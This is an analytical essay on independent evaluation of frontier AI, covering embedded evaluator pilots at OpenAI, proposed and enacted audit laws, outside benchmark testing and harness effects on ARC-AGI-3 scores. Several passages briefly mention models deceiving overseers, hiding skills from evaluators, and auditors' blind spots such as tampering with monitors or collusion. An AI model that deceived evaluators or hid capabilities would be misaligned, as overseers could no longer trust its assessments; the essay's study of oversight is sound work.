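| Publication | Two reports, with methods, conclusions, limitations and questions Apollo couldn't assess | Findings, after redaction | One report, with no results from internal-only models; the unredacted findings go to a board committee | Findings as the work progresses; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
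| Disputes | None found | None found | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the board committee; Transluce may also approach the committee directly | None found |

Some of these terms are better than those evaluators have usually worked under. Transluce has editorial control and will disclose what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Its unredacted findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety work independently of the executives. Findings that the public can't see may therefore still reach people with the authority to act on them.

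The restriction on internal-only models is more troubling, because a main reason for embedding evaluators was that dangerous behaviour may arise in models that only the company's staff use. Transluce is allowed to examine at least one such model but not to publish any results about it. If it found that a released model behaved well and an unreleased one deceived its overseers, its public report could include only the first finding. Transluce could presumably say that the restriction had affected its conclusions, since it is allowed to say so about OpenAI's restrictions in general, but readers would have to guess how.

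Apollo's attestation rule is partly justified, because employees can be mistaken and a careful investigator would want to confirm an informal remark before publishing it. But some important facts exist only in people's memories. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had dismissed a warning and nobody had written it down, Apollo could publish the account only with OpenAI's formal confirmation. Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, which is a useful safeguard, but readers still would not learn the fact itself.

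Goodfire's role is the hardest to describe as assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer. But Apollo thought developers needed outsiders least for jobs like debugging, because developers know their own systems best and already have a reason to fix them.

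### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce expects to see information that has not generally been available to outsiders, but it says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. She also says that no assessor can read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack.

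Her point about Slack is good. A formal record shows what a company decided, but messages may also show who objected and how worried they were. An evaluator who can't read them has to know whom to ask, and may only be able to ask someone OpenAI has picked. Employees may also be reluctant to say something awkward if OpenAI must hear about the conversation first. But a company's messages include personal matters and the kind of short, valuable secrets that are hardest to keep from leaking, so some restriction on them would be reasonable even under the Forum's conditions.

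Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) focuses on who controls the terms of the assessments. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it has given different assessors very different amounts of time and access. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms rest largely on what OpenAI and the assessors have published. The differences in time and access are also less damning than they sound, since a review of test quality needs different access from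 a search through a training run.

Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz agrees that the agreements fall short of the promise, but he is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let credible evaluators in to do valuable work. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. On the terms published so far, Korbak is right about the gap between the promise and the agreements, but it is too early to know whether OpenAI means to close it.

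In a statement reported by WXPR, OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek formal statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

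This argument has some merit, because nobody has run such a programme for long, and a company that gave outsiders unrestricted access to its systems on the first day would be taking a real security risk. Apollo itself recommended expanding access gradually. But the absence of an official standard doesn't explain the limits OpenAI chose. The Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the terms of its pilot, so OpenAI had at least a draft to work from. It could have adopted the conditions on redaction and staff interviews while introducing access to its code gradually.

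The first results will probably not appear until 2027. Transluce's six weeks run into January, and Apollo's four months can't end before the middle of March. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. OpenAI may therefore be deciding how much more access to give Transluce around the time it reads Transluce's first report. Protection against retaliation would make it easier for Transluce to write that report candidly, but Transluce lists none among its terms.

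## The case for licensed auditors required by law

Apollo, METR and Transluce can examine OpenAI's models under contracts that OpenAI could decline to renew. Supporters of licensed auditing want the law, rather than contracts, to grant the right to examine a developer. Large developers would have to undergo regular audits. Only qualified auditors could carry them out, and auditors who did poor work could lose their licences.

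The usual precedent is financial audit. In the United States, the auditors of listed companies answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Two papers adapt this model to AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what auditors should examine and how confident they can be in their conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues focus on the institutions that would license the auditors and inspect their work. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could expect more business if audits became mandatory.

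### Why audit the company as well as the model

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the danger its developer poses. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means judging the whole company by only part of it. They describe four ways it can happen.

Suppose an auditor examines the public version of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, and finds it well controlled. The company's staff may be using a version she never saw, with wider permissions. Or the company may change the system after she leaves. Connecting Heron to a new tool or loosening a filter can change the risk considerably, even if the weights stay the same.

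Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. Heron might refuse a harmful request in a chat but help with it when other software splits the job into many small steps. Finally, the company may secure its public service but leave the model's stored weights poorly protected. A thief who copied the weights could run Heron without any of the safeguards the auditor had checked. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

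They therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of computer use can reveal a large undisclosed training run. Interviews and decision records show who is responsible for what, which helps an auditor judge how far to trust the documents she receives. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a company's own testing, is a good argument for such broad audits.

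Kalkar and colleagues take a different view of what an audit should cover. They want each finding to apply only to one defined use of an AI system, not to the developer in general. A model might need an independent check when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when she uses it to draft emails. This approach would help the employer, who needs to know whether the product works fairly in her own office. It is less suited to the risks from stolen weights or from a model that only the developer's staff use, because those risks can arise before any customer has the product.

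### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level gives the auditor more access than the one before. At the lowest, she mostly has "black-box" access, which lets her question a model and read its answers but not inspect its internal workings. "Grey-box" access reveals some of those workings, and "white-box" access reveals all of them.

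| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safeguards on and off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
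| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training data and logs; records of computer use; past incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; failure to follow policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors or collusion among several parties; compromised hardware |
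| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all computers; hardware inspections; short-notice visits by several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on what the company tells her. At AAL-1 she largely accepts it. At AAL-2 she repeats some of the company's tests, checks that the model she examined is the one customers receive, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. But she still assumes that her samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving her.

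AAL-3 drops most of these assumptions, but Brundage and colleagues think that when the stakes are very high, someone who expects the company to exploit every chance to cheat still wouldn't rely on it. AAL-4 is meant for such cases, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it might one day be needed to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if enough was invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year, but were uncertain about both.

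OpenAI's November pilots show how far auditing practice has come, but neither is an AAL-2 audit of the whole company. Apollo's pilot is about as long as AAL-2 requires and includes some of the required training records, but it covers only four claims about one kind of misbehaviour. Transluce's six-week pilot is closer to AAL-1.

The first compulsory audits would therefore probably catch mistakes and negligence but miss fraud. A licence doesn't help an auditor find what she isn't allowed to look for. The law could partly compensate by making it an offence to mislead her, which a contract can't do.

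### Who would license, test and inspect the auditors

Kalkar and colleagues use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a licensed, expert-led body that checks AI systems against set criteria. Most of their design concerns the other institutions an IVO would need.

Lawmakers would decide which risks and uses require an independent check. A standards-setting body would define acceptable methods, the form of reports and the treatment of uncertainty. A designation and oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs, and for which kinds of work, so an IVO qualified to evaluate AI tutors wouldn't automatically qualify to evaluate models' hacking ability. A separately governed fund would choose and pay the IVO (see the later section on this arrangement). The IVO would then run the evaluation and report what it found, and regulators, courts or customers would decide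 what to do.

In this design the designating body must not run evaluations itself, because that would create a conflict of interest. If it tested Heron and a licensed IVO reached the opposite conclusion, it would have to judge whether the IVO had done competent work while defending its own result. It might also compete for staff and assignments with organisations whose licences it controlled. The body need not be a government agency. Kalkar and colleagues point to ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees, and suggest that a body outside government might be better protected from political changes and limits on public salaries.

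A check of Heron would begin with a written plan stating the question, the version, the intended use, the methods and the evidence the IVO needs. The oversight body would confirm that the request was proportionate. If Heron's developer refused to hand something over, it would have to propose an alternative, and an independent arbitrator would make a binding decision. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't obtain a pass by withholding records.

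The company could dispute the findings or fix the problem and have the IVO test again, but unresolved issues would stay on the record. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would receive a statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and the limitations. OpenAI's pilots offer some of this transparency but have no binding arbitrator for disputes about access.

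Kalkar and colleagues borrow their method of testing evaluators from forensic laboratories. Individual evaluators would take proficiency tests, and where possible the testers would slip simulated cases into their ordinary work without telling them. For example, a tester could train a model with publicly available weights to hide a skill, then record which evaluators found the skill. Good results would count towards a professional certificate that evaluators had to renew periodically. An IVO's licence would depend on its staff holding current certificates.

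The oversight body would also inspect a random sample of completed evaluations, along with any that had serious consequences or drew credible complaints. It could accept an evaluation, require corrections or declare it materially deficient. An IVO that reached an unsupported conclusion would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures would receive no new assignments while the body reviewed its licence. IVOs also couldn't sell advice to the companies they evaluate.

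This system would be much better than leaving developers to judge which evaluators are competent, but it would take a lot of work to build. Many of the bodies it requires don't yet exist, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody has set the criteria for certifying an AI evaluator.

### What the laws require

Several US states have enacted parts of such a system. MLex (2026) reports that Illinois passed the first state law requiring outside audits of large frontier developers in July 2026. California followed in September with two laws on auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported all three laws.

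The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' October 2026 survey of legislation. The two 2027 dates for California come from an executive order by Governor Gavin Newsom, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

| Measure | Status | Who or what auditors examine | Who examines | How often | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, for catastrophic risks | Auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of developers; no named licensing body | Every year | 2028 |
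| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody has to undergo an evaluation | IVOs that the state's Government Operations Agency designates | No required frequency | Application criteria due by 1 May 2027; IVOs need designation by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Creates a register of AI auditors | Auditors registered with the same agency | No required frequency | Main work on the register due by 1 December 2027; auditors must register by 2029 |
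| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026; pilot | AI systems whose companies volunteer | Up to five IVOs that the Department of Consumer Protection approves | No required frequency | None found |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, for catastrophic risks | IVOs that the Department of Commerce licenses | Every six months | Only if enacted |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier models, for catastrophic risks | IVOs that CAISI licenses | Every six months | Only if enacted |

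Illinois requires audits without saying who decides whether an auditor is competent, while California has a way of deciding this but doesn't require audits. California's register may also have little effect at first. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of a 2025 version of that bill, says the bill defined the audits it covered as those required by another state law. If the final text kept this definition, an evaluator that a frontier developer hired voluntarily wouldn't need to register.

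Participation is voluntary in Connecticut, but companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which could encourage them to take part. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad legal protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone else worse off. Connecticut offers narrower protection than that, but the benefit to the public will still depend on how demanding the five IVOs are.

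Both federal proposals fit poorly with the principle that a licensing body shouldn't run evaluations. CAISI already tests models, and under the discussion draft it would also license other evaluators. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, CAISI would write evaluation frameworks and standards, while its parent department, the Department of Commerce, would license evaluators. This is somewhat better, but a single department would still test models, set standards and license evaluators.

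Another weakness is that the audits are infrequent. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading developers. At that rate, a company would release about six models between Illinois's annual audits and about three between the federal ones. Brundage and colleagues would instead audit slow-changing areas, such as governance, once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they occur, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

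The survey by Kalkar and colleagues records no duty to publish an audit's findings under any of these measures. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would at least have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of each annual audit and give the state's attorney general access on request, according to the California Legislature's summary. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI cover many of the risks that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine. But they observed in January that existing rules set few substantive standards and generally required companies only to have safety and security policies of some kind. An auditor who checks a company against its own weak policy may have to give it a good report.

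California may soon address this problem. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reported that Newsom's September order convened four experts and asked for advice on stronger laws, including whether IVOs should work on site at developers. The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It should also be able to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

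CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those who lost their independence or expertise. The experts also want the state to consider assigning auditors to companies. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the work continues. Auditors who could lose their licences for lenient reports would have a reason to resist that pressure.

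These remain recommendations. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the legislature adopts all the recommendations, California will write the standards, license the auditors and possibly assign auditors to companies. Kalkar and colleagues would give these powers to separate bodies. The bill title in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) indicates that an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a new commission for AI standards and safety. The final law relies on an existing agency instead.

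### Are the auditors and their methods ready?

The shortage of qualified evaluators that the Frontier Model Forum described is a problem for this view too. Kalkar and colleagues add that the pool overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Many of them know one another and think about AI risks in similar ways, so even an auditor with no financial conflict may overlook the same things as her friends at the company. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. Licensing could make the shortage worse, because any requirement that excludes bad auditors will also exclude some good ones.

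Brundage and colleagues suggest combining specialists under a lead auditor, who takes responsibility for the whole audit. For example, a large professional services firm might work with a small AI laboratory and a biosecurity expert. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, and academics could retrain. Lead auditors couldn't own shares in the company they audit, but other team members could if they disclosed them. These are sensible compromises, although a team with many subcontractors may find it harder to say who was responsible for a mistake.

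Fear of lawsuits could also reduce the supply of auditors. A small auditor may refuse to examine the riskiest models if a huge company might sue over an unfavourable report. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. The Great American AI Act would go much further, giving IVOs immunity from suit except for wilful misconduct. That would probably attract more auditors, but it would also protect careless ones.

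Money seems a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they warn that these figures are very uncertain. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for large developers in SB 53, California's main frontier AI law.

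A more serious objection is that the methods for modelling AI risk are not yet settled. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why auditors can't simply borrow methods from nuclear engineering. An engineer can list the ways a reactor might fail, break each failure into smaller events, estimate their probabilities and combine them. This works when people can identify most failures in advance. A general-purpose AI model can do so many things in so many settings that nobody can write a comparable list. The EU's code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it would be.

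This is awkward for Illinois, whose audits will concern catastrophic risk. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described and followed its own rules before a release, but experts have no accepted method against which she could check the company's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

Kalkar and colleagues reply that regulators should begin with what auditors can already verify and add duties as researchers validate new methods. Where no reliable method exists, the IVO should say so. This answers the objection to starting audits now, provided the public understands how little early audits establish.

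The remaining worry is that auditing becomes an exercise in completing checklists. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. Companies will work towards whatever auditors measure, even when it stops reflecting real danger, and official standards often take years to change while AI changes within months. Looser standards have their own problem, which is that companies can look for an auditor who interprets them generously. (Kalkar and colleagues cite the credit-rating agencies before 2008, whose case a later section covers.)

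Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals of an audit and let its methods change. Auditors would choose their own tests and could widen an inquiry if they found something unexpected, while developers would agree not to keep the test questions or train on them. The overseer could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions. Repeating audits is probably the best protection, because a second audit may reveal what the first auditor missed, while a completed checklist shows only that the auditor followed the steps. Repeat audits would also require more auditors, who are already scarce.

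Supporters often respond to all these objections by delaying the duty to give the profession time to grow, as Illinois does with its 2028 start. California's experience suggests that a delayed duty risks being dropped before it takes effect. A 2025 draft of SB 53 required annual audits but postponed them so that what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* called a "nascent industry" could meet the demand. A later analysis by the same committee gives the start date as 2030 and records that legislators had removed the requirement to address opposition. Illinois has enacted its duty, but the Great American AI Act would override some state AI laws, so Congress could still cancel the Illinois audits before they begin.

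## The case for testing from outside without permission

A researcher can test a model that is already on sale without waiting for Illinois's audits or signing a contract with OpenAI. She can buy access like any other customer, run her own tests and publish what she finds. Supporters of this approach consider her the most independent evaluator because she needs only the product from the developer.

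But the developer still controls access to that product. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) warn that whoever controls access has a veto in practice, and most of the weaknesses of outside testing come from this.

### How the benchmark keepers work

Epoch AI gives priority to leading models from the main developers. It also tests the best models with downloadable weights, models from outside the United States, and models whose training compute it can estimate. It uses each model's default setting for randomness and runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For most of the benchmarks it runs itself, anyone can read the model's answers and see how Epoch scored them. (FrontierMath is a more complicated case, because OpenAI funded it and Epoch later corrected some of its questions.)

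Repeating a developer's test can produce a very different score. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings but says testers often don't publish enough detail to find the exact cause.

ARC Prize decides for itself which models to test. It normally requires a commercial service to earn more than $10 million a month, because it reasons that a company with so many customers has less incentive to tune a model to one benchmark. It tests leading models on "semi-private" puzzles, which it never publishes. It has to send these puzzles to the developer's servers for the model to answer, so it requires developers to agree not to retain them. It publishes recordings of each ARC-AGI-3 game. Results appear within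 30 days of a new model's release, and sponsors, including some AI developers, can't delay them.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, combines nine evaluations into a single index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm promises identical conditions for every model and discloses the prompts. Other AI models do some of the grading. On its largest test of office work, the firm uses a panel of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias towards models from the same family as a judge. The firm therefore depends on developers' products for some of its grading.

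None of this testing is entirely free of permission. An evaluator who wants to publish on launch day still needs the developer's help. ARC Prize signs confidentiality agreements with some developers, and it published its results for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI launched the model, which it could hardly have done without earlier access. In July, a short testing window for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 limited ARC Prize to running ARC-AGI-3 at one level of reasoning effort, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

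### Moving the standard tests out of the system card

Developers run most of the benchmarks in their system cards themselves, and their methods differ. According to a newsletter from Epoch AI, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, because of infrastructure problems. On the same benchmark, changing only the harness, the software that runs the model through the test, changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A difference between the scores in two companies' system cards may therefore come from their harnesses rather than their models.

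One proposal would give all these tests to an outside body, or to several with different specialities. A developer would submit a checkpoint at least a week before launch. The outside body would run the standard tests by a fixed method and publish the scores on launch day. If the developer preferred its own harness, the outside body would run the tests both ways and report both scores.

This would make system cards much easier to compare, but it requires the developer to cooperate before release. The outside body would also have to trust that the checkpoint it tested was the model customers later received. Researchers who need only the finished product could help check this by repeating some of the tests after launch and reporting any mismatch.

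### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the aim and plan how to achieve it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, so a score of 60% doesn't mean a model solved 60% of the games.

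In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the same model on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The main difference was memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer designed. For Astra, these features preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction to manage long games.

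| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

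Astra did better with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort than it did without them at maximum effort. Oddly, its Standard score was twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so it is hard to know whether this was chance.

The Provider Adapter exists partly because OpenAI complained about the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explained that the harness had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, which it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

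François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

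ARC Prize's official harness seems to have understated what OpenAI's model could do in normal use, as OpenAI claimed. Independent evaluators can still be bad at eliciting what a model can do. ARC Prize responded well by keeping its own harness, adding the other one and labelling the results separately.

The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with another company's model, because both work under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is more useful to a customer who will have those memory features. It is arguably also fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human players could remember their earlier thoughts.

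Whoever picks the comparison can therefore mislead readers with accurate numbers. OpenAI announced at launch that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling with 99.9%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was between that score and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still about eight times Sol's score, so the improvement was real but smaller than the headline suggested.

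A rival could use the same trick against OpenAI. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's own test, then cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built. Comparing that later result with Astra's 62.7% would make the older Claude model look far stronger.

ARC Prize contributed a little to the confusion. OpenAI's launch post quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra had beaten the human baseline on 96% of levels and had effectively reached human parity. That figure came from the Provider Adapter harness, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* repeated the claim without mentioning the harness, an omission the outlet later acknowledged. ARC Prize said in its own post that it wasn't claiming Astra was artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.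 Because ARC Prize was independent, it could publish the lower score and the caveat, but it couldn't make others repeat them.

### Terms of service and the safe harbour

A tester who signs no contract with a developer still accepts its terms of service. These typically forbid customers from bypassing safeguards or seeking harmful output, which someone testing the safeguards has to try. The company may close the tester's account, which ends the research, or threaten to sue.

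In 2024, Longpre and others argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that fear of these consequences was discouraging honest safety research. They thought companies' own researcher access programmes were an inadequate substitute because these reach too few people and aren't independent of the companies' interests.

Under the legal part of the proposal, a developer would promise not to take action against researchers who work in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Technology companies often make similar promises to people who report security holes. The technical part would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. A company's automated systems can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal who types the same request, so a trusted outside body, such as a university, could vouch for the researcher.

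Criminals could pose as researchers. Vetting by an outside body would reduce this risk, but researchers would then need that body's permission. The legal promise alone would preserve more of their independence, although they could still lose their accounts.

Anderljung and colleagues had also recommended safe harbours, partly because evaluators who fear punishment may stick to checklists. They think evaluators need to search for dangers nobody has listed, so this would be a serious loss.

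More recent protections often cover invited evaluators instead. OpenAI's exemption for some non-commercial research applies to evaluators who have a contract, the draft Great American AI Act would protect licensed IVOs, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would protect embedded evaluators. None of these would protect an uninvited tester using an ordinary account.

### What a customer can't test

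Even with a perfect safe harbour, a researcher can test only what the model will answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes outsiders' attempts to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. Depending on how the tester reached the model, a flagged prompt was either refused or sent to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In one Anthropic product, testers couldn't tell from the answer that the switch had happened and had to search the logs for it.

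Vals AI, another testing organisation, scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond in two ways. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, the combination scored 93.18% and came second. When Vals counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model came 94th. Vals also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

These results show a customer what she will receive, and they are some evidence that the safeguards work. They show very little about how dangerous the underlying model would be if someone stole it or got past the safeguards. Outside testing is therefore weakest on the risks that governments and the public most need assessed independently. An invited evaluator, unlike an outside tester, can ask for a version without safeguards.

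Anthropic also required users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms, because Anthropic would have held a copy of its hidden puzzles. In September, Anthropic introduced a system that it said would give customers the same privacy as if it retained nothing, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. This may resolve ARC Prize's objection, but Anthropic set the original terms and decided when to change them.

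Customers also can't test a model before the company sells it, so they can't catch failures during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights, training data or, in many cases, full written reasoning. When a model's weights can be downloaded, researchers can study its internal workings and retrain it on their own computers.

Testing is also expensive. At the prices ARC Prize lists, the twelve Astra runs cost about $360,000 in total. Each exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 cap on a single run, and its post on the results doesn't mention the cap. ARC Prize may have had good reasons to make an exception for such an important model, but few academics could afford even the cheapest run. The results also go out of date quickly. By early December the latest model was GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197*.

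Outside testing is better suited to public reporting than to evaluation or archiving, because the developer can't edit or block the report. It also works well for testing ordinary skills in products already on sale, though not for testing the most dangerous capabilities. Its archives are only partial. Epoch's logs and ARC Prize's recordings preserve what a closed model did, but outsiders can no longer run the model once the developer switches it off.

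## The case for a public agency on the model of weather and budget forecasters

Under the fifth view, a public body would handle evaluation, archiving and publishing. Governments already measure inflation, count traffic and forecast storms, and they use the results to make policy. Supporters want them to measure AI in much the same way, through an agency with staff who don't work for a developer, an archive that would survive the failure of any one company, and a duty to publish. Weather services and budget offices are natural precedents, although weather services fit less well than they first appear to.

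### Proposals for public measurement

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposes that governments build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI. Measurement here means gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring repeats it over time so that officials can see how quickly a capability is improving as well as how good it is today. Governments would check for harms from products already on sale, follow research through benchmarks and publications, and judge how mature AI is in areas that matter to policy. They could hire universities or companies for parts of the work, but would set its objectives and keep the core data and tools.

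Tests of facial recognition show what such an agency's work could look like. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial vision systems from IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and others performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its systems in response. The following year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark want governments to turn occasional studies like these into a continuous stream of results. NIST is also a useful precedent because it was testing other people's products.

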